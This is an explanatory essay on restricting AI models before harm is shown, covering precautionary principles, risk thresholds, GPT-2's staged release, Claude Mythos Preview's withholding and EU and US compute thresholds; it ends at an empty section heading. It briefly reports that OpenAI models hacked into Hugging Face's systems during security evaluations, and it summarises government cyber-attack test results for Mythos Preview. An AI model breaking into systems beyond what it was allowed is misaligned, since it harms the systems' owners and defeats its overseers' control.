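# Restricting AI models before harm is shown: precautionary thresholds and the problem of acceptable risk

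## What precaution, thresholds and acceptable risk mean

Since 2019, AI developers and governments have withheld or restricted some AI models before anyone had shown that the models caused harm. Some had crossed a limit set in advance, and for others nobody could rule that out. Regulators of chemicals, food and medicines have long had to make similar decisions on evidence short of proof, and most of the vocabulary for arguing about them comes from environmental law and the philosophy of decision-making.

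Suppose a company has finished training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In tests, the model gave good advice on growing dangerous pathogens, but nobody has used it to hurt anyone. The company wants to release it next month, and a regulator can allow the release, forbid it, or attach conditions. Waiting for proof of harm could mean waiting for an outbreak, while forbidding every model that might conceivably do damage would block all of them and lose their benefits. The regulator therefore has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to justify a restriction. She also has to decide what risk is acceptable, meaning the level of risk a decision-maker will allow in return for the benefits of an activity.

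### The weak and the strong principle

The precautionary principle is the view that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. German environmental policy had a precursor, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. By 2003, variants of the principle appeared in at least fourteen international documents (Sunstein, 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*).

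The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Governments agreed that when "serious or irreversible damage" threatens, they may not use incomplete scientific proof as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This commits them to rather little, because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing and still lets them consider what a measure would cost.

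In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a strong version of the principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting. It dropped both of Rio's qualifiers, so the threatened harm need not be serious or irreversible and the measures need not be cost-effective. It also said that the proponent of an activity "should bear the burden of proof". Sunstein points out that everything then depends on what the proponent has to show. No company can prove that its product will never hurt anyone. Drug makers face a lighter burden, which AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes as showing that a treatment meets acceptable safety standards. That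 burden allows for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

Precautionary principles can be stricter than Rio's without requiring outright prohibition. The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein follows here, distinguishes four versions of the principle. The last column of the table below applies them to the regulator's case.

| Version | Rule | What the regulator does |
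|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty is no bar to regulation | She may act on the test results, but need not |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | She sets a limit some way short of the capability that worries her |
| Best available technology | Require the best protective technology unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | She allows release with the strongest safeguards the company can build |
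| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | She forbids release until the company has made its case |

Politicians and campaigners have applied the strong form to AI. A bill in the Hawaii legislature would require "affirmative proof of safety" from AI developers and would allow regulation based on speculative evidence. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes the bill at length to attack it. Kyler's August 2026 opinion piece, *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, applies the Wingspread wording directly to AI.

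### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit published on 22 October 2025, is the best-known demand of this kind (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks and that nobody had yet built. The prohibition would last until there is a broad consensus among scientists that development will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

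The signatories do not quite agree on what they signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. Both readings are fair, because a burden of proof that nobody can yet meet is in effect a ban until someone can.

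In Stewart's terms the statement is prohibitory, and it is more specific than Wingspread about what would meet the burden of proof. It still leaves open who counts towards the consensus and how small the remaining chance of disaster must be before development counts as safe. The demand for public consent has a precedent at Wingspread, whose participants wanted an open and democratic process. The institute's own poll found 64% of Americans in favour of waiting for scientific agreement, which is some evidence of public feeling, though the institute is also running the campaign.

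Later proposals vary in how much they would stop. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 would require review before development only for highly autonomous systems whose controllability "is not obvious". A British MP has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes as the latest in a series of private members' bills to curb or control AI.

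### Two objections

Sunstein, a law professor, accepts the weak version as a useful truism, since some people do demand certainty before they will spend anything. He objects that the strong version leads "in no direction at all". Regulating, doing nothing and every step in between create risks, so a rule against creating risk forbids all of them.

His examples come from health and the environment. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he writes that low levels of arsenic in drinking water might, in the worst case, kill over 100 Americans a year. But removing arsenic costs money, and he argues that large expenditures are themselves associated with worse health. Similarly, the regulator may delay a vaccine by holding back the model that understands pathogens.

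Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the effects of regulation elsewhere in the system. Governments are selective about risks in much the same way. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

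This objection seems right, and it rules out the strong precautionary principle as a complete decision rule. But it doesn't show that the risks of acting and of not acting are similar in size, so someone still has to compare them.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different complaint in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Reason quotes against the Hawaii bill. He argued that precaution amounts to "trial without error", and that people cannot try anything if they must first know how it will turn out. When trials become expensive, people also make fewer of them, so hazards that a new technology would have reduced go on doing harm. As examples for AI, Reason lists slower progress on medicines, diagnostics and autonomous driving. It endorses the policy analyst Adam Thierer's alternative, which reverses the Wingspread burden of proof by having regulators treat algorithms as "innocent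 until proven guilty" and rely on actual evidence of harm.

Learning from error requires that the error be survivable, and preferably reversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI, in large part because with a misaligned superintelligence "we may have only one shot". Wildavsky's argument for learning from error holds when a chatbot gives poor medical advice, because developers can find and fix the fault, but not when the result is a pandemic, because a later fix would not undo the deaths.

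*AI Safety* (2024) uses the value of early failure to argue that safeguards might turn a small accident into a large one by letting AI development continue. It compares them to chalk for a climber who is four feet up and certain to fall, because the chalk only lets her climb higher before she does. This argument makes the strong assumption that failure is certain. If that is true, the sensible course is to stop development early, which Wildavsky's admirers would be unlikely to support.

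### Replies from Gardiner and Steel

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to save the principle by shrinking it. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is absurdly timid. Given a choice between an option worth 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another worth 15 or 5, a follower of maximin takes the first. So Gardiner, in an argument of 2006 that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out, confines the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

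1. The decision-makers have no reliable odds for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance fits the pattern, and Gardiner thinks climate change does too. A frontier model might meet the conditions about odds and unacceptable outcomes. The second condition is harder to meet, because people who favour release expect large gains and care about them a great deal. The dispute is often about whether a threat is realistic.

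Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. When those conditions hold, several rules that normally conflict agree, so we learn nothing from such cases about what to do when the rules disagree. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and disputes that Gardiner's rule captures people's intuitions even in the cases Gardiner chose.

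An example by Sven Ove Hansson, which the encyclopedia also reports, shows how far the rules can diverge. A lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate may save it, may be unnecessary, or may fail, and will in any case harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is scored at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the worst result of treatment is −17, a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest shortfall from what one could have achieved. Failing to treat a lake that treatment would have saved gives a regret of 7, and treating for no benefit gives a regret of 5, so this rule favours treatment. Advocates have put forward both rules as the precautionary one.

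Steel's own reply to Sunstein relies on proportionality, the requirement that a precaution correspond to the risk it addresses. He rejects the common proposal to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, because the precaution's side effects may also meet that minimum. He also requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify a restriction must not also rule it out. Suppose the regulator blocks a release whenever there is a scientifically plausible way it could cause mass death. She must then ask whether blocking it could just as plausibly cause mass death, for example by delaying a treatment until it is too late. If so, her standard forbids both releasing and blocking the model, and she needs another standard or a milder measure. Otherwise, she can block the release without contradiction.

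This answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but it gives no number. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines ask that precautions be proportional and consistent with earlier measures, and they also call for an examination of costs and benefits.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a restriction costs $C$, that the harm would cost $L$ if it happened, and that the restriction removes a share $r$ of the risk. Let $p$ be the probability of harm without the restriction. The expected loss is then $pL$ if the regulator does nothing and $(1-r)pL + C$ if she restricts. Restriction pays when

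$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

With $C = 1$, $L = 100$ and $r = 0.5$, the break-even probability is 2%. Experts' estimates of the probability might range from 0.1% to 10%.

| Probability of harm | Expected harm averted | Cost of restriction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1 | Do not restrict: the cost is 20 times the benefit |
| 2% | 1 | 1 | Break-even |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | Restrict: the benefit is 5 times the cost |

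Both camps can do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite policies. Averaging their estimates does not settle the disagreement, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary mean of the two extremes is about 5%, which favours restriction, while the geometric mean, a common choice for estimates that differ by factors of ten, is 1%, which does not. A hundredfold spread is realistic, since *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) notes that experts disagree by orders of magnitude on AI timelines. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same problem with AI sentience, where precaution is supposed to begin once an AI is likely enough to be sentient, but nobody can say with confidence whether a given system meets that threshold.

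The other quantities matter as much as $p$. If $L$ is 2,000 instead of 100, the break-even drops to 0.1%, and even the lowest expert estimate gives no case against restriction. This is roughly the kind of case Gardiner describes. It is also where the argument is easiest to abuse, because anyone can justify a restriction by describing a large enough catastrophe. If people could do nearly the same damage with tools they already have, $r$ is small, so some policymakers ask first about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow. With $L$ at 100 and $r$ at 0.05, the break-even is 20%, above every estimate in the range.

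The formula also omits unknown dangers, so if most surprises are unpleasant, it will make the less familiar option look better than it is. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) addresses this by adding a residual state for possibilities nobody has thought of. One of its rules favours the safe option when the weight on that state, multiplied by the welfare at stake there, exceeds the risky option's advantage in the known states. This states the problem clearly, but the regulator still has to choose the weight without a test that can determine it.

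The regulator's attitude to risk also matters. The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, but many sensible people do not. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown odds. If so, a regulator could reasonably restrict a model at a probability below 2% even if she knew the odds exactly.

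### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Regulators and companies seldom make such a calculation for each model. Instead, they set a threshold, which is a stated level of some quantity at which a duty or restriction begins, and the choice of quantity matters a great deal.

A compute threshold is a limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so a compute threshold is the easiest of the three to apply early. However, training compute is a poor guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount can differ in what they do, and better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

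A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. This is closer to the regulator's concern, but someone has to test the model, usually after training, and testers can miss an ability that users later find.

A risk threshold is set by the probability and severity of harm. The 2% above is one example. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment uses another, excluding risks that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also excludes emerging risks more than two years away. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* objects that the novel risks of advanced AI are the kind these rules exclude. A risk threshold measures what everybody cares about, but applying it requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

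Much AI policy therefore bases its thresholds on capabilities. Several frontier developers have adopted "if-then commitments", which are promises to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. The same paper compares the tests for these abilities to tripwires rather than forecasts, and says that they *partially* escape the reliance on prediction. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach a threshold, but whoever sets it has already judged how dangerous the ability would be and how much risk may remain after the safeguards are applied.

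### Ranking the evidence

Sunstein suggests that the main task for a weak precautionary principle is to match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and stronger evidence still regulatory controls. He does not say what makes evidence about a technology strong. For AI models a reasonable order, from strongest to weakest, is this:

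1. Observed harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during internal security evaluations. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* starts its case for harm-centred regulation from that breach and from a wrongful-death suit over a 14-year-old chatbot user, which Google and Character.ai agreed in January 2026 to settle. After the breach nobody needs to ask whether such a thing can happen. Causes can remain in dispute even so, and a settlement does not establish one.
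2. A controlled trial. Researchers give the model to some participants at random, give the others ordinary tools, and compare how well each group does at a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it. The improvement is called uplift. Volunteers in a laboratory are still not terrorists with a year to spare.
3. A capability test. The model answers questions or carries out tasks by itself. Such tests are quick and repeatable, but between a high score and a real attack lie people, materials and defences that the test leaves out.
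4. Expert judgement. Specialists weigh considerations that no test covers, and then, as with the 0.1% and the 10%, they disagree.
5. Argument. Somebody reasons from premises to a danger without measuring anything, as in the story of the climber. Many warnings about superintelligence are of this kind, and so are many forecasts of the cures that regulation would cost.

The order is rough, since a careful trial can outweigh a badly documented incident and a sound argument can show that a test is useless. The larger difficulty is that evidence tends to arrive from the bottom of the list upwards. By the time researchers had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore recommends using a range of other methods alongside real-world observation. How far down the list a regulator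 should be willing to act depends partly on values. As Steel explains, a judgement about what evidence is sufficient may depend on how bad it would be to err in each direction.

The regulator with the pathogen results has evidence of the third kind. On Sunstein's scale, that might support disclosure, and a controlled trial would be the obvious next step. She could also hold the release while the trial runs. Trade law offers a model in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets members adopt provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. A hold of a few months may prevent little harm by itself, but it is worthwhile if the trial can move the estimates clearly above or below 2%.

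## Two models withheld by their developers: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Anthropic did much the same with a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Each company made the decision itself, and neither could identify anyone its model had harmed.

### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web, and it could continue a given opening for several paragraphs in the same style. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists four possible malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a smaller version,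 which MIT Technology Review later calculated was 8% of the full size, and withheld the larger model, the dataset and the training code.

OpenAI had little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. It had hand-picked samples, an estimate that the model produced something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics, and a version fine-tuned (trained further on narrower material) to write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating. From this it argued that misuse would follow, but nobody had measured whether the model made a spammer or a propagandist more effective. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped only to keep their number small at first while the field discussed what to publish.

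In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a staged release. It planned to publish increasingly large versions and study their effects between releases. The table's last column gives each version's score in a Cornell University survey of how credible people found its text, which OpenAI published with the final model.

| Parameters | Release | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million (at first given as 117 million) | 14 February 2019 | – |
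| 355 million (at first given as 345 million) | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI justified the May release by marginal risk. It said the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It gave no figures for these claims and never said what level of risk it would accept.

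OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up*, published in August 2019, had more evidence to draw on. In another Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI also reported that software for detecting machine-written text was right somewhat more than 90% of the time, when a usable system might need 99.9% or better. If 10,000 of a million posts were synthetic, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both synthetic and human posts would catch 9,500 of the synthetic ones but wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flags would be mistakes.

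OpenAI wrote in August that the findings on credibility made it more cautious about releasing models. In November similar findings made it more willing, because it was now comparing the full model with the 774-million-parameter version that was already public. The full model scored 6.91 for credibility and the smaller one scored 6.72, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI still released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019), and said that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

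### What the absence of misuse proved

For the full model it proved almost nothing, since the public did not have it. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that people would misuse the full model widely once they had it, and $N$ the observation that nobody has seen any misuse. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M\mid N)}{P(\neg M\mid N)}=\frac{P(N\mid M)}{P(N\mid \neg M)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(\neg M)}.$$

While OpenAI withholds the model, $N$ is nearly certain whether $M$ is true or false. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, so observing $N$ barely changes the odds.

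The smaller versions did provide some evidence. By November, the 774-million-parameter model had been public for eleven weeks, and OpenAI had seen discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases. Suppose that, if the full model were dangerous, there was a 50% chance of someone misusing the 774-million version in those weeks and a 40% chance of OpenAI noticing if they did. Then $P(N\mid M)$, the probability of OpenAI seeing no misuse if the full model were dangerous, is 0.8. Someone who initially gave $M$ a 20% probability should lower it to about 17%. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of all threats, which is a reason to keep the 40% estimate low.

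The argument therefore depended mostly on the survey. If the two largest versions are about equally convincing, eleven weeks with little sign of misuse of one is some evidence about how the other would be used. But a spammer also cares how many outputs he has to throw away, and OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text became more reliable and coherent. An average credibility score is a poor measure of how consistently a model produces usable text.

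The delay also depended on other people's restraint. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted staged releases of their own. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Publishing it would have immediately made OpenAI's restriction ineffective.

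### The critics in 2019

Specialists in language processing mostly disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Others objected to how access was given. Journalists had early access under an embargo, but one critic quoted by The Next Web knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. EFF, a digital rights group, linked the journalists' early access to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

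GPT-2 set a record on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the claim that it was "nothing special" was wrong. It lowered the best perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty, from 99 to 8.6. Humans score roughly 1 to 2. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* used this result to defend OpenAI.

Hugh Zhang made a better case for publication in another Gradient article, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that knowing about a virus does not protect people from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are much harder to fool with one. On this view, secrecy about a text generator leaves people more vulnerable to deception. Zhang also argued that outsiders cannot check claims about a model they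 cannot run, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it wanted a delay. He would still have restricted sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, so his argument does not support publishing a model that can break into computers.

People who worked on policy viewed OpenAI's decision more favorably. CSET reports that they largely welcomed an attempt to build norms for publishing risky research, even if this model was not especially risky. That is a sensible reason to rehearse a procedure, but only if the rehearsal imposes little burden. Staged release remained in use, and four years later *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described it as debated but still recommended. The paper also described how Stability AI's staged release failed. The company planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody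 leaked them after 12 days.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at cybersecurity. Defenders can use this skill to find flaws in software, but attackers can use it to exploit them. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, and said it expected other developers' models to reach the same level before long.

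Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it had judged catastrophic risk to be low. For known chemical and biological weapons, for instance, it called the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic therefore restricted the model even though the policy would have allowed it to release the model more widely, and it did so because of a danger that it described without estimating a probability.

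Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access. Under Project Glasswing, eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use it for defensive security work. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. The plan was to let defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable tool.

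Anthropic also made wider release conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less capable model, but did not specify in the announcement how well they had to perform. When it expanded Glasswing that spring, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built good enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

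On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) contrasted the release with the company's position less than three months earlier. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Without a defined threshold for release, outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had made quick progress or its standard was looser than it had sounded in the spring. A US government order took both models offline later that month.

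Anthropic has kept the tiered arrangement. On 6 October 2026 it opened an expanded programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into it.

### What the British tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had early access to Mythos Preview. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's job was to find out whether the model was a large advance over earlier ones, and it could compare them directly because it had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023.

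The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a short exercise, a model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, which no model could manage before April 2025. The second kind simulates a whole attack. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system.

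The comparison rests on only ten attempts per model, of which Mythos Preview finished three and Opus 4.6 none. If the two models were equally good and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three would belong to Mythos Preview by luck about one time in ten. The gap in average steps makes luck less plausible, as does a later test. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model, which the institute tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

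The practice networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings support concern about small firms with neglected systems much more than they support Anthropic's warning of severe damage to economies and national security.

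### The doubters' evidence

Some doubters said that Mythos Preview was simply on trend, and part of the evidence supports them. The institute described continued improvement on the short exercises and called only the improvement on multi-step attacks "significant", and it placed both in a context of rapid progress. By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also completed The Last Ones in its best attempts, according to a chart published by The Decoder. Anthropic judged the overall gains of its own model, Mythos Preview, to be above its previous trend, but it was assessing general capability rather than cyber skill.

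A model that is on trend can still be dangerous, because a steady trend can cross a safety threshold. But the doubters' point does affect the value of withholding, since a model on trend will soon have rivals. Anthropic had acknowledged this, and Glasswing makes sense only as a head start. OpenAI's model finished the same test about five weeks later, so the head start over other leading developers was short. The lead over criminals may have been longer, since OpenAI could also restrict its model.

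Doubters also tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with smaller models. If testers give a smaller model the few lines of code that contain a flaw and ask what is wrong with them, they have already done most of the searching, and success shows only that Mythos Preview's skill at recognising a flaw was not unique. To match the original claim, the smaller model would have to search the whole program without being told that it contained a flaw, and the testers would have to count its false alarms. If it could do that at a similar cost, the marginal risk of Mythos Preview would be small and the restriction hard to defend.

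### How the two cases compare

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Samples, language benchmarks and imagined misuses | Flaws in real software, security benchmarks and a government body's tests |
| Main cost of withholding | Slower research and less outside scrutiny | Lost sales, and lost benefits to everyone outside the programme |
| Who could check | OpenAI's research partners, and groups able to build a copy | AISI, Glasswing partners and the maintainers of the affected software |
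| Duration | Nearly nine months, until OpenAI published the full model | Nine weeks until a safeguarded successor; vetting for the fullest access continued in October 2026 |

Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI, and it made some of that evidence checkable later. It could not publish unrepaired flaws, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. The hash does not prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it unaided.

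The costs are harder to compare because nobody published an estimate for either case, but a rough break-even calculation is possible for Mythos Preview. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year, which is about $87 billion over nine weeks. Suppose the delay cost Anthropic and its would-be customers $1 billion. If withholding the model prevented all the extra cybercrime that a general release would have caused, the delay broke even if that extra crime would have been about 1.2% of the total. If it prevented only half, the figure is 2.3%. The $1 billion is a guess, and the $500 billion is not much more reliable. But giving everyone such a model without safeguards could plausibly raise cybercrime by one or two percent, so the delay looks reasonable. It looks less reasonable if defenders wasted the nine weeks, because the delay would then only have postponed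 the harm.

By the same comparison, the case for withholding GPT-2 is weaker. Several groups had copies, so withholding it removed only part of the risk, and the harm in question was more and cheaper spam and propaganda. Withholding it also sacrificed little, because GPT-2 was a research result that OpenAI was not selling, and the smaller versions were available for much of the work. But OpenAI could not take the weights back once it had published them, whereas Anthropic runs its models as a service and can block a request or close an account. OpenAI therefore had a reason to go slowly even if the model was not very dangerous.

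### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also saying that the product is powerful. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a theory that OpenAI withheld the model because it knew reporters would cover a dangerous AI more eagerly, which would raise the company's profile and the perceived value of its safety work. According to Zeus News, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the claim as clickbait. Some people were still suspicious seven years later. The day after Anthropic's announcement, a Hacker News user called surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, and a commenter complained of years of overhyping by AI companies.

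The charge is plausible as a claim about motives. OpenAI briefed journalists first, and Anthropic's announcement also served as a product launch, listing famous partners and the prices participants would pay once the credits ran out. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the motive is only a reason to require evidence beyond the company's word.

The evidence on Mythos Preview included outside testing as well as the company's own claims. The institute used its own tests and published the model's failures along with its successes. Even Jowers (2026), who told security professionals in *Mythos or mirage* to look past the marketing, used the institute's results to do so. The independent developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and called extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. His agreement is slightly stronger evidence than a partner's would be, because he was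 one of the people the restriction shut out.

The outside tests rebut the accusation that Anthropic made up the capability. They do not establish that a general release would have led to serious attacks or that nine weeks was the right delay, and the institute did not claim otherwise. The tests also depended on Anthropic choosing to give the institute access, which is a further weakness because another developer could announce a danger and let nobody test its model.

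Outsiders also confirmed GPT-2's capability, since groups replicated the model and OpenAI's partners studied it. They could not confirm that convincing text would lead to harm, and the critics were right that OpenAI had claimed more than it knew about this. OpenAI had hedged the claim carefully, but few of the headlines did. People who remember a false alarm are slower to believe the next warning, even when the next company has better evidence. Neither column of the table includes this effect.

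## Training-compute thresholds in US and EU law

OpenAI and Anthropic each judged one finished model. A law has to cover every developer, and each developer should preferably be able to tell before training ends whether the law applies to it. Both the United States and the European Union chose to measure training compute. The US set its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2023, and the EU set a stricter one at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

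### Estimating training compute

A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs

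$$C \approx 6ND.$$

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

which is nearly four times the EU threshold and 38% of the US one. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, is of this size. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, reports the same figure for it from RTR, the Austrian regulator. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

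Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs $1.9\times10^{20}$ operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach $10^{25}$ operations in a little over five weeks and $10^{26}$ in about a year. They estimate that renting the chips for the final training run would cost about \$7 million at $10^{25}$ operations and \$70 million at $10^{26}$, assuming a low rental price and excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

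The estimate is less clear for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose one has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion per token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives $4.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting all of them gives $9\times10^{25}$ FLOP, far above the EU threshold. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complained that none of the policies specified which count to use, and recommended including every expert.

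### What the two thresholds triggered

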